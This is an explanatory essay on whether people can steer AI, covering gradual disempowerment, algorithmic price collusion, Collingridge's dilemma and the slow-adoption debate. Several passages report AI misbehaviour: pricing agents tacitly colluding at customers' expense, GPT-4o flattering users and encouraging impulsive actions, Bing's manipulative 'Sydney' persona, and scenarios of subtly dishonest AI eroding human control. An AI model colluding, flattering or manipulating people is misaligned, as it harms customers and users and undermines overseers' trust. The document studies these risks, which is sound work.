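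If one program cut its price, the others punished it by charging low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Repeated play could preserve human review in the two-firm game in much the same way, but that would benefit everyone, whereas the high prices preserved here came at the customers' expense.

Language models also set prices in repeated competition in the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they reached high prices and profits without instructions to collude, apparently in part because they predicted that rivals would retaliate against a price cut. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high the prices went.

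High prices also depend on the number and type of competitors. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents that gave future profits a lot of weight settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level. Three such agents reached 36 percent, though more slowly, while four reached only 11 percent and five only 3 percent. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level throughout 1,000 rounds because the Q-learner did not respond to the language model's attempts to cooperate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise found that agents sustained high prices in some deployments but not others.

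These are simulations, and real markets have more sellers, changing costs and customers who wait for a sale. But programs do compete with programs in practice. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research showing that automatic repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, though that alone doesn't show that customers pay more.

Sellers could spread such behaviour without understanding it. A shopkeeper might try two pricing tools and keep the more profitable one without knowing that it earns more because it avoids price wars. However, its advantage depends on what her rivals use. A tool with 1 percent of the market might earn nothing extra when other shops use different software, so it would not spread like the exaggerating agents. It would do better in a town where most shops already buy their software from the same company.

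Shopkeepers have little reason to complain about the result, but customers have reason to, and they can't escape it by shopping elsewhere if every shop's program behaves the same way. A competition authority might help them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that the authorities don't need to know a program's reasoning, because they already judge executives by their actions.

### Five hundred million users and a flattering model

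In April 2025, selection by users changed ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers on several measures, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further toward agreeing with users.

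OpenAI then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This second round of selection favoured the same trait as the first. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

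The episode fits Hendrycks's warning of two years earlier well. Users who gave a thumbs-up to a kind answer did not intend to create a model that would tell everyone they were right. Neither did OpenAI, whose published guidelines discouraged flattery. But the company chose to train on the ratings and to release the update despite its testers' doubts, so its staff directed each step without intending the result.

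They also corrected it quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for flattery before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

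This supports Boudry and Friederich's picture of developers as breeders who can remove a trait they dislike. But the correction came from a company that could see the overall pattern, had kept the old version and could replace the new one for everybody at once. Users' separate ratings had helped to cause the problem rather than correct it. The flattery was obvious within days, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice a milder version, especially if users kept rating it highly. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't withdraw the copies on other people's computers.

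## How power can shift without a decision

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model because its staff still ran the service and knew how to restore the old version. They had power over it, meaning they could command resources and affect outcomes. A system can hold this kind of power without wanting it. Suppose millions of savers put their pensions into funds that buy whatever shares an index lists, and a formula picks the list. The formula then moves a great deal of money and influences which companies can raise capital cheaply. The savers never agreed to give it this role, since each of them only picked a fund with low fees.

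These savers can still move their money, so they have lost little. Premise 3, that people's separate decisions add up to control of the whole, would be much harder to defend if people gave power away like this and could not get it back.

### Companies and states

Long before AI, people built powerful things that had no wishes of their own. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651, and the British political theorist David Runciman developed the comparison in *The Handover* (2023), which treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents. A company can own land and owe debts long after its founders have died, and it can carry on even if all its employees leave, one at a time. A state can repay a loan that no living official agreed to.

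These agents have made billions of people richer and safer, and they have also fought world wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes Leggett, a critic of corporations, who called them "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and claimed that weak regulation can leave a company legally obliged to harm people for its shareholders' benefit. That probably overstates the law, since courts usually give directors a lot of room to decide what is good for a company. But a director who keeps giving up profits for the public's sake may well lose the job.

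Every state and company so far has consisted of people, who can object to what it does. A clerk can leak a document. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow failed to seize the Russian parliament partly because soldiers would not attack it. If software did the work of the clerk and the soldiers, a state or company might keep its power but lose this restraint.

### Reverse adaptation

Large organisations can also change what people want from them. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner called this reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. People are usually thought to start with a goal, choose a tool to achieve it and judge the result by that goal. Winner thought that in a society full of large technical systems, the available tools often shape the goal instead. The wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car. Factory standards, such as speed, spread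 to the rest of life. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a matter of words per minute, whereas Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read.

Winner described five ways in which large systems come to shape the things that are supposed to direct them. These systems include managers, engineers and officials, who do all of this, often for sensible reasons. A manufacturer that plans years ahead can't leave its prices to chance, so it buys its suppliers, uses its size to dictate terms or signs long contracts, which gives the market less control over it. Railways, oil companies and utilities gained influence over the agencies that regulated them. An organisation that has finished its job looks for another one, as NASA did after the moon landings. Winner remarked that aircraft firms needed the contract for a new bomber, and their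 cities depended on those firms, even though the country might not need the plane.

The last two ways concern the public's wants and fears. Companies advertise until people want what the companies are best able to make. An organisation that holds most of the information about its field can also announce a threat or shortage that outsiders cannot check. American power companies did both in the 1970s, spending millions to advertise electrical luxuries while warning of an energy crisis.

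Winner did not call the resulting wants false. Someone who wants an automatic garage door really does want it, but partly because a company needed customers. Winner conceded that people's wants have always depended on what was available, but he thought companies now shaped them far more deliberately.

Some of Winner's examples ended badly for the organisations involved. Congress cut NASA's share of the federal budget from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975, and in 1971 it stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner. Winner suggested measuring how much public and consumer spending followed each pattern, but did not do so himself, and he said that reverse adaptation was neither universal nor inherently wrong. Voters can resist this tendency when they are paying attention. Like NASA, an AI company that has already paid for its data centres has a reason to find new uses for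 what it built.

### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Winner's companies still needed customers, workers and votes, which gave people some hold over them. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI removed that need. They use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Their argument has six claims:

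1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
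5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey. Every system in the story may do what its user asked.

Explicit control is easy to recognise, as when people vote a government out, boycott a company or go on strike. Implicit control works even when nobody is trying to exercise it. A ruler who wants a strong economy has a reason to build schools, whether or not parents can vote. South Korea and Taiwan educated their people under authoritarian governments, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped both become democracies about two generations later. They suspect that people underrate implicit control because no one has ever lived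 in a society without it.

The protection people get from being needed is also easy to overrate. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour, and that dependence gave the slaves very little. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have committed terrible crimes while relying on people, but argue that a society that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses, which has limited how badly things could go. That limit does not ensure good treatment. Much of the good treatment came from explicit control, which people often won by threatening to withhold labour that others needed.

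### The economy, culture and the state

To show how much the American economy still revolves around people, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of gross domestic product, and payments for labour around 60 percent. People mostly make things for other people, who can buy them because they earn wages. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want.

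Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may learn the new tasks as well as the old ones. Companies would have strong reasons to let it, since they can copy software in minutes and don't have to pay payroll taxes or follow workplace safety rules for it. Expecting automation may also speed it up. If a student expects software to replace translators before she graduates, she will study something else, and agencies that expect the same will stop training beginners. Both choices leave fewer human translators to fall back on. Sharma and colleagues expect that before people compete with AI working alone, they will have to compete with other people who work with AI assistants.

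Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, an idea could spread widely while harming everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The pattern did little harm, and people spread it because they found it fascinating. The example shows that one model's behavior can pass to other models through human culture, but it does not yet show that culture can continue without a human audience.

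The argument about the state is similar at its core to Dean Ball's worry that automation could let rulers govern without anyone's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. The rulers of such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else. AI could also help rulers watch citizens more closely and break up protests before they grow.

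Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence one another in harmful ways just as easily as they can keep one another in check. They mention the tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a good remedy in one system may move the problem to another. Suppose that AI puts half of a country's workers out of a job, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the former workers now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. They have therefore lost one means of stopping a later government from ignoring them. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives officials more say over what citizens read.

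### Richer, with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities have little say in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

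A small calculation shows how the relative kind can turn into the absolute kind. Suppose people receive 90 of the 100 units of income in an economy, and automated companies spend the other 10 on their own expansion. The economy then grows to 10,000 units, of which people receive 500. They are more than five times richer, though their share has fallen from 90 to 5 percent. They can buy more food, medicine and entertainment if the economy produces more of them, but nobody can produce more land. If people and companies all spend the same fraction of their income on renting a fixed amount of land, people's share of it also falls from 90 to 5 percent, which leaves them an eighteenth of the land they had to live and farm on.

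The calculation leaves out who owns the land. If people own it, they will collect rent from the companies, and their income will not stay at 500. Much of the case for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on whether people would keep what they own.

### Whether owners and voters keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that people, or at least some of them, would still have income if wages ended, because people own the companies and the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can make so many copies of them that competition drives those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than half and give the money to people. Competition doesn't force anyone to let machines own property either, since an owner can let an AI system run a business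 without supervision and still keep the profits. Christiano made a similar objection to the production web.

According to the notes, most people might lose nearly all their power, but not everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and their AI systems, if honest, will warn them before they lose control. A group that small could probably reach an agreement, especially since its members deal with one another repeatedly. By the notes' estimate, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

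This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but most people could still lose it. The objection doesn't defend premise 3 either, because if a few dozen people end up in control of the whole, everyone else's separate decisions have not added up to control of anything.

Owners may also lose their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to factory owners. However, the aristocrats lost it to other people, and many of their families stayed rich for generations. Ownership can also become a formality if overruling an AI system loses money. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that still has the legal right to decide, but when it overrules its AI system, the share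 price collapses because the system's strategy was better.

Well-aligned AI may also serve a company or ministry whose interests already differ from those of the public and its own staff. Aligning AI well with such an organisation would make the organisation more effective without making it more humane.

Voters' position is harder to judge because no state has yet managed without its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, relies on a comparison with oil states. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on citizens while giving them very little say. These two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

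Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests that citizens can keep control of a rich state if they have firm control before the money arrives, which fits the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still need their citizens. But Norway's government also needs Norwegian nurses, soldiers and engineers. Oil states can show what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes, but not what would happen if it didn't need the people at all.

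*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest version of the theory it criticises. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, along with hundreds of firms that adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully honest. Firms and individuals gain an advantage by handing over more decisions, and they come to believe things that justify this, such as that events 20 years away don't matter. Many people prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Those who worry about it tend to start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. The notes describe this version as more convincing than expected. It requires many people to be wrong about the same thing for a long time, and AI systems to stay slightly misaligned even though millions of them could be working on the problem.

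### Whether the loss must be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and this is probably the weakest step in their argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone causes neither loss. Shareholders who hand a company to a manager keep the right to dismiss her, and a parliament that gives a central bank control of interest rates can take it back with a new law.

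*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way the means of restoration might disappear. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its staff get less practice at judging. Eventually nobody has the expertise or the standing to challenge the machines' decisions, although people still vote and hold office. A whole government could lose its skills this way. The evidence from colonoscopy suggests that such a loss can be temporary for individual doctors, but those doctors had colleagues, textbooks and recent experience to draw on. A ministry that had not written its own budget for 30 years would find it much harder to start again.

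People in a weak position have often gained power. Most British working men could not vote in 1860, and nearly all could by 1918. They had leverage because the country could not function without its miners, dockers, railwaymen and soldiers. A population whose work nobody needed would have to gain power by other means, such as persuasion, law or the goodwill of those in charge.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because the process is slow, people can study it as it develops and respond better than they could today, whereas a sudden seizure of power by machines or a small group may leave no time. People who are losing everything also have a very strong incentive to act. But if people lose influence while their incomes rise, most may see no reason to act until they no longer can.

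Estimates of the danger vary widely. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of any of these scenarios is very uncertain. There are no past cases to calculate a rate from, so Critch's number is one well-informed person's judgement.

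### Jedlička's objection that people fight back

The fullest criticism so far came in August 2026, in *Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička discusses Kulveit and colleagues' account alongside a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. He welcomes their attention to society but thinks both accounts are still technologically determinist, because they describe people sliding towards disaster without serious opposition.

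Jedlička says that both accounts contain only positive feedback, which strengthens a change, as when companies use profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules and then earn more. They leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when layoffs lead to strikes that slow automation. He discusses social mechanisms that could provide such feedback or create several possible paths.

People respond to what they believe, which may differ from the facts. If depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

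Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers did. He imagines a future conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has put out of work.

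Institutions also lead countries to develop differently. A single law, the Gauge Act of 1846, settled a long dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks. Jedlička expects early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models' weights, to have similarly lasting effects. The European Union strongly protects workers and China's government tightly controls the economy, so he doubts that AI would spread there as it would in the United States, or that disempowerment would be global.

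Finally, as AI enters family life, some people may become attached to it and defend it, while others may rebel against it. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people resist anything that seems to limit their freedom.

These mechanisms lead to what Jedlička calls a social singularity. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence advances so fast that it transforms the world. A social singularity would be an abrupt break in society caused by people expecting that point. If enough people believed that machines were about to take over, they might change how companies develop AI, or stop companies from developing it, and so prevent the takeover they expected.

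Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. They mention strikes, protest and revolution mainly to explain how AI could weaken them. But he exaggerates in saying they ignore negative feedback. They spend a whole section on whether states, markets and culture could correct one another, and argue that the corrections may backfire. They also anticipate differences between countries, and fear that countries that hold back will fall behind those whose people have lost the most influence. They say plainly that people can still intervene. Their warning will have been useful, rather than mistaken, if it provokes enough resistance to prevent what it describes.

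His historical examples are also less reassuring than they first appear. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios could not yet make films without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that dependence on human work. The examples are good evidence that people will resist, and some evidence that they should do so while employers still need them.

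Jedlička also concedes that he is offering a wider range of possible futures rather than a forecast. He accepts that a government might crush an uprising and come out of it stronger, that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that people might permanently lose control even while living peacefully alongside AI. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how smooth and uniform the path would be.

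### What the income figures show

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income as one sign of human economic influence, and wrote that it had stayed "remarkably stable" in the United States for over a century. That is no longer a good description. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, puts the share in the early 1950s at 65 percent. On another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less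 than half of that income.

The two measures differ because the second covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn. Each shows a real fall, but comparing either directly with the 60 percent figure would exaggerate it, because that figure comes from a slightly different measure.

The decline in the labor share began long before current AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the labor share in the business sector as 63.9 percent in early 2000, and the Bureau was already writing about a long decline in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. From early 2000 to the third quarter of 2026, the share fell by about 0.4 points a year. At that rate, it would take about 125 years to reach zero. Between the first and third quarters of 2026 it fell by one point, which would be five times the average rate if it continued. But the Bureau revised its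 first-quarter estimate from 54.1 to 53.7 percent, so revisions can be almost half as large as that drop.

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, total hours worked would probably be falling. The Bureau's figures show that hours rose by 0.2 percent over the year to the third quarter, while output rose by 2.6 percent. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, barely above the 2.2 percent average since 1947, but it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) had earlier listed the first effects of AI as one possible reason output was growing faster than hours, alongside greater efficiency and a better allocation of workers.

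Much of the gain is going to owners. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year, while workers' hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation. These figures look more like the concentration of economic power that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts than a transfer of power to machines. AI may have had little to do with either figure.

Gradual disempowerment could be under way while employment is steady, because its effects might appear late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the first years of automation, since people are still needed for the remaining tasks. The economy would look healthy in those years, but wages then collapse before machines can do everything.

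Wages measure influence only indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from human authors. These measures would fit the theory better. A pensioner with no wages can still vote, shop and write to a newspaper, and a well-paid manager who approves whatever the software recommends may have lost influence without losing any income.

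## Whether people can set the direction together

Defenders of human control can give up premise 3, which says that separate decisions add up to control of the whole, and still keep their conclusion. On this stronger version of their view, people control technology by acting together, through laws, agreements and shared norms. Two firms that would each lose money by keeping human review can lobby for a fine on either firm for dropping it, and drivers who can't individually end a traffic jam can vote for a railway.

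The counterexamples to premise 3 don't refute this version, but it offers less assurance. People buy things without anyone organising them, but somebody has to propose a law, find support for it and enforce it, and they may do this badly or too late.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why laws often come late. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

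Suppose a technology will do $5 billion worth of harm unless people remove it, and removing it would cost $1 billion in the first year and 30 percent more each year after that. Removal is worth the money through year 7, when it costs about $4.8 billion, but not in year 8, when it costs about $6.3 billion. If clear evidence of the harm arrives in year 8, people will sensibly leave the technology in place, even though removing it would have been worth the money in any earlier year. They would do better if they found the evidence sooner or if the cost rose more slowly. If it rose 10 percent a year, removal would be worth the money through year 17.

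Collingridge distrusted forecasts, so he advised people to prefer technologies that they could change cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong.

People sometimes know more about a technology's harms early on than the dilemma suggests. American health experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, soon after companies began adding it. Drivers kept using leaded petrol for most of the century, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People had a warning but lacked the will or the power to act on it.

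Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI, but unevenly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's effects are unforeseeable and that policymakers should react quickly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Correction can be very easy, as when OpenAI replaced its flattering model within days. It is much harder once many companies have rebuilt their work around a model, or once anybody can download it.

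### What people have given up

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology, but deny that people can forgo one entirely if it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. The table lists some attempts at restraint.

| Technology | What people gave up | Who can check | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Austria | A finished power station | Anyone, since reactors are hard to hide | Since 1978 |
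| Nuclear weapons | For most countries, a weapon without equal | International inspectors and foreign spies | Since 1970, with a few exceptions |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap gases for refrigerators and spray cans | Any laboratory that samples the air | Since 1989, with one large known breach |
| Human cloning | A possible way for a few people to have children | Nobody routinely | Nearly 30 years |
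| Exports of strong encryption from the US | Sales abroad, and some privacy | Almost nobody, once the software was online | Collapsed in the 1990s |

Nuclear power fits the determinist claim well, because Austrians could burn gas and dam rivers instead, but substitutes may not be the whole explanation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power. A reactor accident mostly harms people nearby, so a country that cuts corners on safety endangers itself. And a country without reactors has no military reason to fear a neighbour that has them. Restraint of this kind is easy both to begin and to abandon. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but Sweden still runs six reactors.

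Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else can replace them, and observe that many countries built them. Nine countries have them today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A determinist can reply that countries such as Japan and Germany rely on American weapons, which partly substitute for their own, and that nobody has persuaded the United States or Russia to disarm. So people have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not prevent their invention and have not eliminated them.

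The effort was enormous. Kapoor and Narayanan list an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. (Plutonium also works, but is hard to make too.)

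The ozone treaty is a better counterexample to the determinist claim. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. Good substitutes eventually became available, but when governments signed, companies were not yet selling them for some major uses, such as air conditioning in cars. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again when it seemed likely. Barnett and colleagues treat the presence of a substitute as a fact that decides whether restraint will work, but with CFCs the prospect of restraint helped to produce the substitute.

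Governments could also tell when someone cheated. In 2018 researchers monitoring the air reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Others soon traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Human cloning is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the ban on it has hardly been tested and might not withstand a serious test. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it. But Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that cloning would take decades to bring benefits. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and few people want to have a child by cloning. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most of his colleagues learned of it only then, and a Chinese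 court sent him to prison only after the twins had been born.

In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years because the software spread through the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan say that court rulings and executive action ended the restrictions, and that encryption then made online banking and shopping possible. Both accounts are probably right. If so, the case is evidence that software is hard to contain and that people can use their institutions to correct a bad rule.

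### Paying for an alternative

Governments can also redirect technology by making a better alternative cheaper. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels.

This worked for solar power because of a learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. After *n* doublings the price is

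*P* = *P*₀ × 0.8ⁿ

For the price to fall to a tenth, the number of panels must double a little over ten times, which means about 1,300 times as many panels. Hardly anyone would buy the first, expensive panels just to save money, so the process might have stalled without subsidies. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed solar producers high prices for 20 years. German households paid for this through their electricity bills, and people everywhere now buy cheaper panels.

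Redirection has a great advantage over a ban, because nobody has to check that others comply. A country that ignored the effort to make solar panels cheap can't make them expensive again, and will probably buy some. But redirection is also less thorough than a ban. Renewables produce about a third of the world's electricity (Drago's figure of close to half is nearer their share of generating capacity), and carbon emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024.

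Drago wants people to do something similar with AI by investing in systems that help workers instead of replacing them. One kind he suggests is a model that learns one person's knowledge and works on that person's behalf. Another is a powerful system confined to a narrow problem, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold. Since there are more individual customers than companies, he expects makers of such tools to improve them faster. He thinks the opportunity may not last, because people who have lost their incomes can't buy tools.

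The comparison with solar power has a weak point. Solar electricity is the same as electricity from coal, so customers switch as soon as it is cheaper. But a worker with an excellent assistant still needs a salary, and an employer who can do without the worker may prefer to. Subsidies could make the assistant better and cheaper without changing that.

### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people will have time to direct AI. They reject technological determinism and describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". In their view, this does not require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

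"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and changing how organisations work. Invention can be sudden, but organisations take decades to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, and to hire and train workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly companies could put each version on the road.

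In the meantime, people can develop many kinds of control. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who must approve every action tends either to approve them without checking or to lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering. A company can give an agent access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a safety limit, and make its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

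Narayanan and Kapoor also think that regulators know how to end a race to the bottom. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines once competed by neglecting safety, because customers and workers couldn't easily judge it and the companies didn't pay for the harm until laws made them. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done best, while the more aggressive Cruise had its licence revoked and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently. Researchers still argue about what harm social media feeds have done, whereas it is easy to tell whose car hit a pedestrian. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, and with it the kind of rivalry that worried Dafoe most.

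Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they still believe the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They don't want to protect institutions exactly as they are, though. For example, they want to know whether clinical trials could be quicker, because trials will hold up the cures if AI finds new drugs faster.

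That is a sensible question, but it creates a difficulty for their argument. A slow trial delays a good drug, but it also gives doctors time to discover that a drug is dangerous. If reformers remove the bottlenecks, they lose some of the time that the hope for control depends on. Kapoor and colleagues would rely instead on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread through the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws and built better browsers and operating systems, rather than restricting computers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, whether or not the customer used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done too little of this.

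### The fastest adopters

The strongest objection is that a few fast adopters may matter more than many slow ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive" users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most programs for predicting things like crime or insurance risk still use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies with a survey in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. The survey doesn't show how much the doctors relied on ChatGPT, but it suggests that individuals can adopt AI without the institutions that are supposed to slow adoption.

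The AI Futures Project worries most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without going through committees as a hospital would. If the company uses that model to build a better one, the company's abilities could grow far faster than anyone else's ability to supervise them. Embarrassment doesn't always slow companies down either. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its makers took it down briefly, and millions of people continued to ask it for facts.

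Evidence since then supports both sides. Working hours in the United States are still rising, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the software company that told its engineers to double their output did so in less than a year, while human review declined. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected poorly controlled AI to do badly in the market. But Anthropic released the more reckless version of Mythos 5 because its employees found it more usable, though it later produced a safer one.

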